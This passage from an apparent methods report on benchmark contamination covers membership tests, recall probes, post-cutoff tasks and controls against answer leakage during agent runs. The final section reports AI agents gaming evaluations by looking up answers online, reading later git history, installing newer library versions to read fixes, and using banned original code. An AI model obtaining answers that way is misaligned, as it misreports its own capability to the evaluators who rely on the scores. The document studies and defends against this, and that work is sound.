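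Membership tests are more reliable when they combine many texts. *Scaling Up Membership Inference* (Puerto, Gubri and colleagues, 2024) argues that membership inference works on language models only when the tester presents multiple documents. Maini and colleagues combined several membership measures into one statistical test, which correctly identified training data in every part of the Pile without false positives. The test needed about 1,000 text sequences, plus comparable text that the model had not seen. *Detecting Data Contamination in LLMs via In-Context Learning* (2025) reports an AUC of 99.9% for separating whole datasets that a model trained on from those it did not, but its method also responds to training on related data. These methods might show that a model trained on the speedrun's repository as a whole, but they are much less suited to testing for a single record, which may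 differ from its predecessor by only a few dozen lines.

### Repeated scoring and the permutation test

*Proving Test Set Contamination in Black Box Language Models* (Oren, Meister and colleagues, 2023) avoids the need to find comparable unseen text by using the order in which a benchmark's items appear in its public file. If that order is arbitrary, a model should assign it a higher probability than other orders only if it has memorised the file.

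The tester joins the items in their published order and records the probability that the model gives to the whole text. Then the tester shuffles the items m times, records the probability each time, and calculates

p = (number of shuffles with a higher probability than the published order + 1) ÷ (m + 1)

Suppose the model gives 2 of 99 shuffles a higher probability than the published order. Then p = (2 + 1) ÷ (99 + 1) = 0.03. If the model had never seen the file, the published order would rank this high only 3% of the time. With 99 shuffles, the lowest possible p is 0.01, which occurs when no shuffle has a higher probability than the published order. Reaching a p of one in 100,000 would take 99,999 shuffles.

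Oren and colleagues therefore also devised a version that needs less computation, which splits the list into blocks. For each block, it calculates how far the published order's log-probability exceeds the average for shuffled orders. A t-test checks whether these differences are above zero on average. They trained a model with 1.4 billion parameters on ordinary text plus ten test sets, each inserted between 1 and 100 times. The test detected all seven sets inserted at least ten times and missed all three inserted once. In further runs, the test was reliable down to about four copies.

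Unlike Min-K% Prob, the shuffling test has a known false-alarm rate, but only if the items have no natural order. A chronological list of speedrun records violates this assumption. The times fall from 45 minutes to 31.4, then 24.9, and so on, and a model with no training data about the contest can still predict a falling sequence. It would give the published order a higher probability than almost any shuffle, and the test would falsely indicate contamination. Deleting the dates and times would only partly solve this, because later records build on earlier ones. For example, an entry about a change to Muon makes more sense after the entry that introduces Muon.

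Oren and colleagues had this problem with MMLU. They excluded 14 of the benchmark's 57 files because their test flagged them for BioMedLM, GPT-2 or both, though neither model could have seen them. BioMedLM was trained only on medical literature, and GPT-2 is older than MMLU. A tester could run the same check on the speedrun with GPT-2, which also predates the contest. If GPT-2 assigns a higher probability to the chronological order too, a low p-value for a newer model is not evidence of exposure.

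The test also detects only copies of the list itself. It would miss a model trained on everything written about Muon but not on the file in which Zhao and colleagues list their speedrunning tasks. The list's 19 tasks are also very few for this method, which was validated on test sets of at least 500 items. The method is more useful to builders of large benchmarks who want to check later whether their file has leaked. For this purpose, Oren and colleagues ask builders to shuffle the items before publication and to announce that they have done so.

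### Asking the model

Testers can access most commercial models only through a chat interface. The most thorough published example of checking a model's memory this way is OpenAI's *Why SWE-bench Verified no longer measures frontier coding capabilities* (February 2026). SWE-bench Verified consists of 500 programming tasks from public Python projects. The agent gets a description of a problem and the code from before the fix, and its solution must pass tests that it can't see.

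OpenAI became suspicious when GPT-5.2 solved 31 tasks that the company considered almost impossible. In one of them, the hidden tests required a parameter named edit_only, which the task description did not explicitly ask for. GPT-5.2's written reasoning included the fact that the web framework Django had added this parameter around version 4.1. A badly specified task can therefore accidentally test whether a model remembers the solution, because passing it requires a detail that a solver is unlikely to guess.

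For the wider audit, OpenAI had GPT-5 question the chat version of GPT-5.2, Claude Opus 4.5 and Gemini 3 Flash Preview about every task. OpenAI gave GPT-5 the task's identifier, its description, the original fix and the tests. GPT-5 had 15 turns to draw out what the other model remembered, and it could change the instructions, the question and the opening words of the model's answer. After each turn, a judge model rated how much new information about the task had appeared. A second judge then checked the strongest cases to make sure that GPT-5 had not revealed the answer itself, and people reviewed the examples that OpenAI published.

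All three models reproduced specific details:

- GPT-5.2 received a task identifier and part of a sentence saying that a login function shouldn't query the database when the username is None. It named the right file and method and wrote the exact new condition, which also covers a missing password.
- Claude Opus 4.5 received the identifier and topic of a task from the astronomy library Astropy. It named the file and method, and quoted a comment and the four lines of code beneath it word for word.
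- Gemini 3 Flash received only an identifier. It produced details of the task description and the full fix, including the new pattern for valid usernames and the line numbers.

Some of these examples are stronger evidence than others that the model knew the answer. A programmer could have guessed half of GPT-5.2's condition from the hint, though the part about the password is harder to guess. Claude Opus 4.5 quoted the lines that the fix deleted. Those lines were in the public code before the fix, so the model might have learned them from an older copy without seeing the fix. Gemini 3 Flash had no such help, and its answer is the clearest sign that a model had memorised a solution. OpenAI did not publish the share of tasks that each model remembered, so the audit establishes that memorisation occurred but not how common it was.

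OpenAI ran the same procedure on SWE-bench Pro, a newer benchmark with longer tasks. Signs of memory were much rarer and weaker there, and no model could reproduce a complete fix word for word. OpenAI recommended switching to it but later withdrew the recommendation in *Separating signal from noise in coding evaluations*, for reasons unrelated to memory. Automated checks supervised by humans found faults in 27.4% of the 731 public tasks, and a separate review by software engineers found them in 34.1%. Some tests required unstated details, while others accepted incomplete solutions. OpenAI estimated that about 30% of the tasks were broken.

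By then, the best pass rate on those tasks was 80.3%, so a model must have passed some of the broken ones. Weak tests explain part of this. Lucky guesses or memory could explain the rest, but the second audit did not cover that. A trustworthy score therefore requires more than a low rate of recall.

Liu and colleagues used a much lighter check in *IdeaScientist* (2026), a paper about a system that proposes research ideas. The system may search only literature from before January 1, 2026, but the models inside it might remember later papers. That could raise its score, which depends partly on whether its proposals go beyond the literature it can search. Liu and colleagues therefore picked ten later papers at random and asked each of five models what the papers contained, giving only the titles because the abstracts would have revealed the content. No model recognised a paper in any of the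 50 queries.

Liu and colleagues point out that this check can't detect memory of a method or of a paraphrase. The sample is also small: if a model had memorised a quarter of the later papers, a random sample of ten would still have about a 6% chance (0.75¹⁰) of including none of them. One of the five models, GPT-OSS-120B, came out in August 2025 and couldn't have seen any of the papers, so its ten queries effectively served as a control. The check also didn't include famous older papers, which would have shown whether this kind of question can bring out knowledge that a model does have.

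The experiment by Reddy M and Karmakar shows why a test of memorisation needs a control for guessing. Besides their web search, they hid one word of each MMLU question, or one of its wrong answers, and asked six models to fill it in. They counted a question as memorised if the model restored the exact word or at least half of the wrong answer. By this standard, the models had memorised 72.5% of the questions on average, five times the share that the web search had flagged. But the comparison rate for the missing word, about 0.002%, assumes that a model without memory of the question would pick a word at random from the whole vocabulary, whereas anyone who knows the subject can guess far better from context. Newly written questions would have shown how well the models could guess, but the experiment didn't include any.

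### A recall probe for a research result

For a research target, the probe should ask separately about the name, the mechanism, the numbers and the code, because a model may know one without the others. With Muon as the target, the questions could be:

1. Name: which change to the optimiser set a NanoGPT speedrun record in October 2024?
2. Mechanism: how does Muon turn recent gradients into an update?
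3. Numbers: what are the three coefficients in Muon's original code, and what were the record times before and after?
4. Code: what did the original function look like? The grader counts only arbitrary details such as comments and variable names, since a good programmer could write the rest from the description.

Each question needs a new conversation, because the second question reveals the answer to the first. Web search and any memory of earlier conversations must be off. The tester should write the answer key beforehand, ask each question several times, and have someone grade the answers without knowing which papers are controls. If an interrogator model varies the questions, as in OpenAI's audit, it should probe the controls as thoroughly as the other papers.

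Testers can use two kinds of control to measure guessing. The first is real papers published after the model's training cutoff. The model cannot have trained on these, so a correct answer comes from general knowledge or a revealing title. The second is invented papers with plausible titles and methods, which show how readily the model describes something that doesn't exist. The tester can write these in the style of the target's period, so that a difference in age is not mistaken for a difference in exposure, as happened in the early membership tests. The tester should also include a few famous older results, because if the model won't answer questions about those, its failure to answer questions about the target is not evidence that it doesn't remember the result.

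Suppose a tester probes 20 target papers, 20 post-cutoff papers and 20 invented ones, with these invented counts of answers that match the key:

| Question | Targets | Post-cutoff papers | Invented papers |
|---|---|---|---|
| Name, from a description of the problem | 9 | 1 | 0 |
| Mechanism, from the title | 15 | 7 | 6 |
| Numbers, from the title | 8 | 0 | 0 |
| Arbitrary details of the code, from the title | 5 | 0 | 0 |

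At first sight, the model knows the mechanism of 15 targets. But it also got 7 of the 20 post-cutoff mechanisms right, so titles alone often suffice. If h is the share of matches among the targets and g is the share among the post-cutoff papers, a rough correction for guessing is

remembered share = (h − g) ÷ (1 − g) = (0.75 − 0.35) ÷ (1 − 0.35) ≈ 0.62

By this estimate, the model remembers about 12 of the 20 target papers. The estimate assumes that the model always answers correctly about a paper it remembers, and that the titles in both groups make the answers equally easy to guess. The similar result for the invented papers, 6 out of 20, makes the second assumption more plausible. The estimate doesn't show which 12 papers the model remembers.

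The numbers are more informative about individual papers, because the model never guessed them for a control. If matches were equally likely in both groups of real papers, the chance of all eight falling among the 20 targets would be

C(20, 8) ÷ C(40, 8) = 125,970 ÷ 76,904,685 ≈ 0.0016

where C(n, k) is the number of ways to choose k items out of n. The tester can label these eight papers as remembered. If they are among the 15 whose mechanism the model described correctly, seven papers remain uncertain, and for the other five the probe has found no sign of memory.

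The model's confidence doesn't help resolve the uncertain cases. If it also described 11 of the invented papers as though they were real, a fluent description of a target paper is weak evidence that it remembers the paper, unless the details are correct.

### What a positive or negative result means

When a model reproduces arbitrary details and fails on the controls, the tester can conclude that information about the target result reached it in training, but usually can't tell which document the information came from. *Language Models May Verbatim Complete Text They Were Not Explicitly Trained On* (2025) shows that a model can complete a text word for word even when its training data did not contain that text, at least under definitions of membership based on n-grams. The exact source rarely matters for a research test, because an agent that knows Muon's coefficients knows about Muon whether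 it learned them from Jordan's repository or from a copy.

The model's answers about the code and the numbers matter most for a replication task, while its answer about the mechanism matters most for a rediscovery task. This is because a model that can explain Muon in its own words already knows most of what it is supposed to discover, even if it can't recite a line of the original code. Searches for copied text and membership tests are weakest in this case, so the question about the mechanism needs the most careful controls.

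A positive probe also doesn't show that the agent used what it knew. Answering a question about Muon is easier than thinking of Muon when faced with a slow training script. The probe's first question comes closest to that situation because it doesn't name Muon.

A negative result justifies only a weaker conclusion, that these questions, asked in this way, brought out no more than the controls did. The model may have learned the result under another name, or a different prompt may be needed to bring it out. Developers also train commercial models not to reproduce their training data word for word, and *Can Large Language Models Reliably Correct Errors in Low-Resource ASR?* (2026) notes that this can hide memorisation. A refusal to recite code is therefore weak evidence that the code was absent from the training data, especially if the model also refuses to recite famous code that was almost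 certainly included.

A negative result is stronger evidence if the same questions got the model to recall well-known older results, and if the tester asked about the mechanism as well as the text. But as Angulo and colleagues point out, questioning a closed model can't verify that something was absent from its training data. The tester needs a target result that nobody had published when that data was collected.

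## Building tasks from results the model cannot have seen

A model cannot have memorised a result that was still unknown when its developer collected the training data. Testers have looked for such results in papers newer than the model and in papers still awaiting publication. Others have written new problems, or changed a known problem so that the published solution no longer works. These methods take more effort than reusing a famous result, and most of the tasks stop being safe from leakage once developers train newer models.

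### Turning a recent paper into a task

*ResearchGym* (Garikaparthi, Patwardhan and Cohan, 2026) builds five tasks from machine-learning papers presented at conferences in 2025. In each task, the agent gets the paper's datasets, its evaluation code and the older methods that the paper used for comparison, but not the paper's own method. The agent must then find a method that beats the older ones. The five tasks contain 39 sub-tasks, most of which apply the method to a different dataset or setting.

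Garikaparthi and colleagues chose their papers from 1,387 that four leading conferences had singled out for distinction. GPT-5 filled in a form on each one, recording details such as whether the code was public and how much memory the experiments needed. Filters based on these forms left 90 papers, from which the researchers picked five by hand. They rejected papers whose experiments ran for days or relied on restricted data, and some that improved on earlier methods by only a point or two. Some of the five chosen papers still report small gains. In the task on continual learning, where a model must learn new categories without forgetting old ones, the paper's method reaches 88.01% accuracy, compared with 86.75% for the best older method.

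The tester then has to date each result by its first public appearance, because conference proceedings come out long after the work is finished. Garikaparthi and colleagues looked for preprints, which researchers post before formal publication, and found that two of their five papers had been online since October 2024. *BioStudyBench* (Li, Karim and Gensbigler, 2026), a benchmark of biomedical studies, used the earliest date found on preprint servers, on journals' websites or in print, which ruled out 95 candidates with earlier preprints.

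In machine learning, a result may be public before its preprint. Muon appeared as a speedrun record, so its date is in the contest's history, not on a preprint server. ICLR, one of the main conferences, posts submissions online during review. The continual-learning task is based on an ICLR paper whose preprint dates from 22 January 2025, but the submission had probably been public since the previous autumn. A talk or thesis can also disclose a method before the preprint.

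A result must have first appeared after the latest cutoff among the models tested. Garikaparthi and colleagues used GPT-5's cutoff of 30 September 2024. Li and colleagues tested eight models with cutoffs between September 2025 and June 2026, so they used only studies that first appeared between July and September 2026. They started with 404,019 records from PubMed, a biomedical literature database, and ended up with 25 tasks.

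Removing the method is harder than deleting a file, because it also leaves traces in shared functions, settings files and option names. The continual-learning paper modifies LoRA, a way of adapting a large model by training small added matrices, and the older methods in the same repository use LoRA too. Garikaparthi and colleagues kept the general LoRA code, although they recognized that it might steer agents towards similar ideas. In more than 20 runs on this task, every agent proposed LoRA plus a penalty for changing important weights, so the code may well have had that effect. Two of the researchers compared their edits line by line to settle doubtful cases. They also tried having language-model agents remove the method, but the agents did it badly.

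Finally, the tester puts the withheld method back and checks that the published gain returns. Garikaparthi and colleagues reproduced the papers' scores with small deviations. Without this check, a missing library or a faulty dataset could make the task impossible, and the tester would blame the agent. The check also shows whether the gain is achievable within the agent's time and hardware limits.

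GPT-5 had three attempts at each task, with 12 hours and $10 of model use per attempt. It beat the best older method on the main sub-task in only one of the 15 attempts, and it completed 26.5% of the sub-tasks on average. The successful attempt was on a task about explaining a model's predictions from time series. GPT-5 scored 0.589 on one of the two measures, against 0.448 for the best older method and 0.463 for the paper's own method. It scored 0.525 on the other, below the older method's 0.573, but its average across the two measures was higher than either method's.

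These low scores are not evidence that GPT-5 had never seen the papers. In separate runs, Garikaparthi and colleagues told the agent the core idea of the withheld method but gave it no code. On two of the tasks, the agent implemented the idea and still scored below the older methods. An agent that remembered the idea might have failed in the same way, so the argument that GPT-5 had not seen the papers depends on the dates.

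### Why a stated cutoff is weak evidence

Outsiders can't check a developer's stated cutoff, and Li and colleagues warn that a model may have been exposed to a result published after the cutoff, in the main training or in later stages. A tester should therefore look at the margin between the cutoff and the result's first appearance. The margin was 21 days for the earliest paper in ResearchGym. In BioStudyBench, whose studies date from July 2026 onward, it could be as little as one day for Claude Opus 5.5, because Anthropic gives the model's cutoff only as June 2026. For GPT-6 Astra, which has a cutoff of 30 April, the margin in the same benchmark is at least two months.

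Sorting the results by date is one way to check whether a thin margin has allowed leakage. If a later training stage had included some of the new papers, the model would probably do best on the oldest of them. Numbers from Li and colleagues allow a rough check. They gave GPT-6 Sol the research questions of 2,131 recent studies, without data or tools, and asked it to predict the findings. For studies that had found an effect, the model correctly predicted both its direction and its statistical significance 85% of the time for July, 82% for August and 83% for September. These rates show no sign of leakage, although they wouldn't reveal a handful of leaked papers.

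A separate problem is that a finding can be easy to guess even when it is too new to be in the model's training data. GPT-6 Sol reported no knowledge of the findings of 1,814 of the studies, but it still predicted 81% of the effects in that group correctly. This was partly because it usually predicted an effect, and few studies had found none. When a study had found no effect, the model's prediction was right only 16% of the time.

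When a new machine-learning result is easy to guess, it is usually because it has a close predecessor. The method withheld in the continual-learning task trains the size and direction of LoRA's updates separately. DoRA, a well-known method from February 2024, seven months before GPT-5's cutoff, had already separated size from direction in LoRA training. An agent that adapted DoRA would have done some real work, but less than a tester might assume from the target paper's date.

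Li and colleagues reduced the effect of guessing in two ways. They gave lower priority to findings that GPT-6 Sol had predicted from the question alone, and they ran every remaining task both with and without data and tools. The eight models passed between 24% and 51% of the tasks without data and tools, and between 56% and 95% with them. GPT-6 Astra rose from 50.7% to 94.7%, and the 44-point difference is a better estimate of what its analysis contributed than the final score alone. In a rediscovery task, a tester could similarly ask the model for its best idea before it runs any experiments, then see how much the experiments add.

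Earlier experiments had shown that models keep using later knowledge even when told to ignore everything they learned after a certain date. Li and colleagues therefore decided against using older results with such an instruction, although this would have been easier.

### How a task expires

A post-cutoff task is safe only for models whose training cutoff falls before the result was made public. The table compares the dates of the first preprints of ResearchGym's five papers with the cutoff Garikaparthi and colleagues used, and the earliest and latest cutoffs Li and colleagues list for the models they tested in 2026.

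| ResearchGym task | First preprint | GPT-5 (cutoff 30 September 2024) | Qwen3.8 27B (cutoff September 2025) | Claude Opus 5.5 (cutoff June 2026) |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Matching images and text | 21 October 2024 | 21 days after the cutoff | 11 months before | 20 months before |
| Replaying experience in reinforcement learning | 23 October 2024 | 23 days after | 11 months before | 20 months before |
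| Continual learning | 22 January 2025 | 114 days after | 8 months before | 17 months before |
| Explaining time-series predictions | 5 June 2025 | 248 days after | 3 months before | 12 months before |
| Splitting materials-science text into tokens | 9 June 2025 | 252 days after | 3 months before | 12 months before |

All five tasks were new to GPT-5, according to its stated cutoff, but none is new to any of the eight models in BioStudyBench. A model with a cutoff at the end of 2024 could have been trained on the first two papers but not the other three, so a tester would have had to drop only those two tasks. Garikaparthi and colleagues also ran Claude Opus 4.5 and GPT-5.2-Codex, both released after they had set their cutoff rule, so anyone using those results should compare the papers' dates with these models' cutoffs.

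The tasks can also leak through the benchmark itself, because Garikaparthi and colleagues released their code along with records of everything the agents did.

BioStudyBench will expire too, once developers release models with training cutoffs after September 2026, and some of its tasks will expire earlier. Li and colleagues propose repeating their selection process for each generation of models. But scores from different sets of tasks aren't directly comparable, since a new set may be easier. Testers can partly solve this by running older models on the new tasks. A study too recent for the newest model to have seen is also too recent for older ones, so all of them can be tested on the same tasks as long as the older models remain available.

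### Papers awaiting publication

Tests built on unpublished work can tolerate more error about dates. In *Can AI agents conduct open-ended AI research?*, Kirgis, Kapoor and colleagues (2026) gave agents the central questions of two papers submitted to the NeurIPS 2026 conference but not yet public. They call this a shadow evaluation, because the agent works on the same question as the original researchers without access to their paper. One paper was about the personas that language models take on, and the other was about detecting when the tabular data given to a model has changed in character. Each paper's authors wrote the question for the agent, without hinting at promising approaches, and later graded its work as they would a conference submission.

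The agent, built on Claude Opus 4.8, had six days, $3,000 of model use, rented processors and open access to the web. It read the literature, ran hundreds of experiments and wrote a complete paper on each question. The graders rejected both papers, scoring them 2 and 1 out of 6. They objected to the choice of data and to conclusions that did not follow from the experiments. Another run on the second question, using GPT-5.6 Sol in a different scaffold, had many of the same weaknesses. OpenAI and Anthropic have since released stronger models, so the grades are out of date as a measure of what agents can do.

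Both graders noticed that the agent's first hypotheses resembled the ones they had started with. If the work had already been published, a tester would have had to consider whether the agent remembered it. Here, the agent and the researchers probably drew on the same literature. This matters when judging rediscovery tasks, because an agent can arrive at the original researchers' ideas without having seen their results.

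An unpublished paper may still leave traces, such as a talk or a draft that someone pasted into a chatbot whose owner trains on conversations. Its authors are the best people to ask about such traces. Once the paper is published, developers could also include it in the training data of later models. The personas paper, for example, became public after the experiment.

Graders who know the question this well can judge the work in detail, but they also know that an AI wrote it, and they may prefer their own approach. Two of the researchers, Kapoor and Arvind Narayanan, are known for their view that runaway self-improvement in AI is unlikely to happen soon. They acknowledge in AI as Normal Technology's *AI agents can't yet do open-ended AI research* that this position could affect how they conduct such studies. Kirgis and colleagues published the reviews and most of the records so that others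 can judge the work, but withheld the agent's logs and paper for the question that was still secret.

### New problems and altered ones

Testers can also write their own problems instead of taking them from research papers. Wijk, Lin and colleagues wrote seven for *RE-Bench*, including speeding up a program for graphics processors and fine-tuning GPT-2 to answer questions. Each comes with a starting solution, a way to measure progress and a machine with one to six H100 processors. A newly written problem has no published answer, but well-known techniques may be enough to solve it. Garikaparthi and colleagues rate *RE-Bench* as only partly protected against contamination. Wijk and colleagues have also released the problems and the agents' attempts, so newer models may have trained on worked solutions.

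Another option is to alter a known problem so that the standard answer fails. RE-Bench's Restricted Architecture problem requires the agent to build a language model without using division or exponentials. The usual transformer design needs both, so the agent can't solve the problem by reproducing transformer code from memory.

A tester could alter the NanoGPT speedrun in a similar way. Contestants use Muon for the weight matrices inside the network and a different optimiser for the table that turns tokens into lists of numbers. If the tester moved most of the parameters into that table, Muon would update a much smaller share of them. Before using the altered task, the tester would need to run the published recipe on it to confirm that most of the recipe's gain had gone, and find at least one other improvement to show that the task was still possible.

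*TasteVal* (Jaffe and Sherburn, 2026) requires that none of its eight tasks have a solution online, and that reusing a solution to a similar problem without much thought not score well. It measures how well a model chooses experiments and learns from the results. The model under test describes each experiment, and a coding agent carries it out. The coding agent is the same for every model and human expert.

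Jaffe and Sherburn wrote the tasks from scratch, spending about 30 hours on each. They checked the written plan against their criteria, then reviewed trial runs by agents. After that, a person tried to cheat the scoring and then tried to solve the task honestly. They haven't released the tasks and describe them only as a group. The one example they published, about choosing training text in nine languages, comes from a task they did not use. The experts who provided the human baseline saw only a short summary before they began.

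The models can search the web during a run, so the rule against transferable solutions has to hold even when an agent finds related work. Indirect evidence suggests that it does. Jaffe and Sherburn had a model classify 540 of the submitted solutions by how much they departed from the literature. Most solutions followed an existing recipe in runs less than half as efficient as the expert baseline, while most combined several known techniques in more efficient runs. Copied recipes scoring badly could explain this pattern, but weaker models may also rely more on standard recipes and run worse experiments. None of the 540 solutions contained a component new to the literature, so although the rule may prevent agents from copying whole solutions, they can still reuse published components.

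Keeping tasks private also has a practical limit, because testing a commercial model on a task sends that task to the company hosting the model. The tester then depends on the company not to train on it.

### Whether secrecy keeps a benchmark useful

If leaked answers were the main reason that benchmarks wear out, private ones should last longer. Akhtar, Reuel and colleagues (2026), in *When AI Benchmarks Plateau*, a study presented at ICML 2026, looked for such a difference among 60 text benchmarks and found none worth the name. They call a benchmark saturated when it can no longer separate the best models. Their index is

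S = exp(−R²), where R = (best score − fifth-best score) ÷ standard error of that difference

The index is near 1 when the top five models' scores are too close to distinguish, and near 0 when they are far apart. Of the 60 benchmarks, 29 scored 0.7 or higher. The best predictors of saturation were age and the number of test questions, with older and smaller benchmarks more often saturated. The effect of size is partly built into the index, because the standard error shrinks as the number of questions grows.

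The comparison of private and public benchmarks is weak because only four of the 60 were private. It also covers only one point in time, so it doesn't directly measure how fast either kind saturates. At most, it suggests that keeping a benchmark private isn't enough to keep it useful.

It is not evidence that leakage is harmless, because the index measures how close the top scores are, and they can be close whether or not memory has raised them. Suppose a benchmark has 400 questions and the best and fifth-best models score 90% and 85%. Akhtar and colleagues use the square root of the number of questions, here 20, when they estimate the error, which gives

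standard error = √(0.90 × 0.10 ÷ 20 + 0.85 × 0.15 ÷ 20) ≈ 0.104

R = 0.05 ÷ 0.104 ≈ 0.48, and S ≈ 0.79

Suppose that memorisation added 20 percentage points to every score, so that the scores without it would be 70% and 65%. The same calculation gives S ≈ 0.89. The benchmark counts as highly saturated in both cases, and the version with the large leak looks slightly less saturated. High saturation could therefore mean that models have mastered the subject of a private benchmark or memorised the answers to a public one. To tell these cases apart, a tester needs evidence about whether the models have seen the answers.

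Jaffe and Sherburn treat saturation as a separate problem from leakage. They kept their tasks private and also chose problems where the best possible score is far above what experts reach, so that much stronger models would still have room to improve.

### What unseen tasks cost

| Source of the tasks | Example | Size | Human comparison | What ends the protection |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Recent papers | ResearchGym | 5 tasks with 39 sub-tasks | The papers' own results | Newer training data, or training on the released tasks |
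| Recent papers | BioStudyBench | 25 tasks | The studies' findings | Newer training data |
| Unpublished papers | Shadow evaluations | 2 papers, 5 runs | The judgement of the papers' authors | Publication of the papers |
| New problems, since released | RE-Bench | 7 problems | 71 attempts by 61 experts | Training on the released problems and solutions |
| New problems, kept private | TasteVal | 8 tasks | 24 experts, at least 2 per task | A leak of the tasks |

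These tests are small, so their results are uncertain. If the 15 ResearchGym runs were independent, a single success would be compatible with a true success rate anywhere from about 0.2% to 32%. The real uncertainty is greater because the runs included three per task and so were not independent. In BioStudyBench, the first- and third-placed models passed 94.7% and 93.3% of their attempts, a difference of one attempt in 75. In a shadow evaluation with two papers, an agent that could write an acceptable paper half the time would fail on both a quarter of the time.

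In TasteVal, Claude Opus 5.5 was 2.3 times as efficient as the expert baseline, with a 95% interval from 1.15 to 4.37, even though each model attempted each task six times. Jaffe and Sherburn attribute most of this uncertainty to differences between tasks, which are often tenfold or more. More runs on the same tasks would therefore narrow the interval only a little. Narrowing it further would take more tasks, which are more expensive to add than runs.

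Most of that expense is skilled labour. Jaffe and Sherburn put the average cost of an expert's attempt at $9,123, including computing, or about $219,000 for all 24. Wijk and colleagues collected 71 attempts of eight hours each. In the shadow evaluations, the team spent more than a hundred hours reading the agents' logs, in addition to the days the graders needed. Adding tasks based on recent papers is cheaper if much of the selection is automatic, as in BioStudyBench, but people still have to clean the repositories and confirm the results.

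Even then, the comparison with humans is open to dispute. A published result takes months of work, while an agent in ResearchGym had 12 to 24 hours. In TasteVal, the baseline is the best expert attempt on each task, so hiring more experts would tend to raise it and make the models look worse. Wijk and colleagues found that whether agents or experts did better depended on the time allowed. The best agents of 2024 scored four times as high as the experts when both had two hours, but the experts were narrowly ahead with eight hours and scored twice as high as the agents with 32. Those agents are long out of date, but the choice of time limit still affects any comparison with people. A tester who replaces the NanoGPT speedrun with an unseen task to avoid leakage also loses the speedrun's long record of human effort, which is one of the best human baselines available.

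## Keeping the answer out of reach during the run

A result that was unknown when a developer trained the model may be easy to find online by the time an agent tries to reproduce it. Li and colleagues chose studies newer than the models, but those studies are all public, so an agent with open web access could look up their findings, just as it could for older studies. A recall probe can't rule out this kind of leakage, because it tests the model's memory and not the files in the agent's working directory.

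Angulo and colleagues treat run-time leakage as specific to one model, in one scaffold, at one time, so testers have to check every run for it. CAISI, the Center for AI Standards and Innovation at the US standards agency NIST, found large differences between models when it searched its old evaluation logs. On Cybench, a set of hacking puzzles in which the agent must find a secret string, GPT-5 took the string from an online source three times and o3 once. CAISI found no such case for any other model.

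Settings also differ between testers. CAISI found that it had been running SWE-bench Verified with internet access while others ran it without, and the benchmark's documentation did not specify either. *Cheating On AI Agent Evaluations* (Hamin and Edelman, 2025) reports that models succeeded by looking up the answer in at least 0.3% of CAISI's Cybench logs and at least 0.1% of its SWE-bench Verified logs. These low rates come from 2025 models and are a poor guide to newer ones, which search their surroundings more thoroughly.

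Readers of a published score can rarely tell how the tester handled this. Angulo and colleagues examined 21 documents reporting evaluations in which the system could access outside information. Only one fully described the controls, and only 38% mentioned them at all.

### Where the answers sit

| Place | How the agent gets the answer | Control | Cost in realism |
|---|---|---|---|
| Open web | It finds the paper, a summary or a later discussion | No network access, or filtered search | The agent can't consult documentation and literature as a researcher would |
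| Authors' repository | It downloads the code or a copy of it | Block the repository and its known copies | Small, unless the tester blocks the whole hosting site and ordinary libraries with it |
| Version history | It reads changes made after the starting point | Delete all later history before the run | Almost none, since researchers at the time had no later history |
| Newer packages | It installs or opens a library version that includes the method | Fix every version at the starting date | Old versions may not work on current hardware |
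| Cached model weights | It loads a model that already achieves the result, or reads the model's settings file | Empty the caches and supply only listed models | The agent may have to train something that a researcher would download |
| Comments and file names | It reads the name of the method or paper | Rename files, remove telling comments, and have a second person check | Code with fewer comments is harder to follow |

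Version history is the best-documented of these routes. Most software projects use Git, a program that stores every past version of the code. If a tester sets the files back to an earlier date but keeps the history, the agent can display the later changes with an ordinary command. The evidence comes from tests of software repair, but a research repository has the same weakness. If a tester sets a copy of the speedrun's repository back to record 2, its history may still contain Muon.

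*Dissecting model behavior through agent trajectories* (Gupta, Chaturvedi and colleagues, 2026) measured the effect on SWE-bench Pro by running the same tasks with and without the later history. Removing it lowered the score of Claude Opus 4.6 from 57.45% to 50.58%, and that of GPT-5.4 by 3.32 percentage points. Opus 4.6 had used one command to display the correct fix in 4.67% of the tasks. Its score fell by more than that, almost 7 points, so it may also have read fixes by other means, or chance may have widened the gap. When Gupta and colleagues instructed agents to inspect the history, the leak raised the score of Qwen3.6 27B by 17.13%. A model that rarely looks at the history therefore gains little from the leak unless the prompt tells it to look.

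An incomplete clean-up is easy to mistake for a complete one. *Claw-SWE-Bench* (2026) found that its set-up removed later history from Python projects but not from projects in other languages. For those, it deleted only the link to the online repository, so the local copy still held the fixes. The paper compared eight models on 300 tasks before and after correcting this. No model scored higher after the correction, and Claude Opus 4.7 scored 8 points lower.

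File and folder names can help the agent find the right entry in the history. In *DistDebug-Bench* (2026), a test of diagnosing faults in distributed systems, folder names contained the number of the original bug report, and agents searched the history for it. The builders renamed the folders and deleted the later history. Removing the history cut the share of GPT-5.4's attempts flagged by their leakage check from 28.3% to 1.1%. In a speedrun task, a folder name like "record_3_muon" would give away the idea by itself.

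Packages are harder to control because agents often have a good reason to install them. CAISI saw o3 use a package manager to install the newest version of the library it was supposed to repair, then read the corrected source code. In a rediscovery task, a current optimiser library could give the agent Muon as a ready-made function. Pinning all packages to the versions available at the starting date prevents this and makes the comparison fairer to the human contestants, who had to use the versions of their time.

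Other leaks come from simple oversights. CAISI left the solution to a Cybench puzzle in a configuration file, and agents found it. To catch such leftovers, a tester can search the whole environment, including hidden folders and caches, for the target's name, its authors, its distinctive numbers and the lines it added to the code.

### PaperBench's ban on the authors' code

PaperBench (Starace et al.) tests whether agents can rewrite the code behind 20 papers from ICML 2024. Agents can browse the web, but they are banned from using or viewing the original code. Each paper has a blacklist of websites, including the original repository and any other replication online. The machine-learning PhDs who provided the human baseline worked under the same ban, although they could use AI assistants.

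The ban matters because so much of the grading concerns the code. Of the 8,316 items in the checklists, 3,674 ask whether the agent has correctly implemented something, 4,076 whether a given step ran, and 566 whether the results match the paper. The items form a tree, in which each branch receives the weighted average of the scores below it:

score of a branch = Σ (weight × score of each part) ÷ Σ weights

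Suppose a checklist has two branches with weights 2 and 1. An agent that satisfies everything in the first and half of the second scores (2 × 1 + 1 × 0.5) ÷ 3 ≈ 0.83. An agent that copied the original repository could satisfy many of the implementation items without understanding the paper. It would still be unlikely to get full marks, because Starace and colleagues found that the original code often doesn't reproduce the whole paper and lacks the single script that PaperBench requires. The rerun on a fresh machine also helps distinguish real results from numbers the agent typed in.

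To detect violations, a program searches the agent's logs for blacklisted terms and saves a few lines of context around each match. A person then decides whether the agent used the banned source. Starace and colleagues found 10 violations in 646 runs, or 1.5%, and set the scores for those runs to zero. The true number may be higher, because a search for listed terms would miss a copy of the code on an unlisted site.

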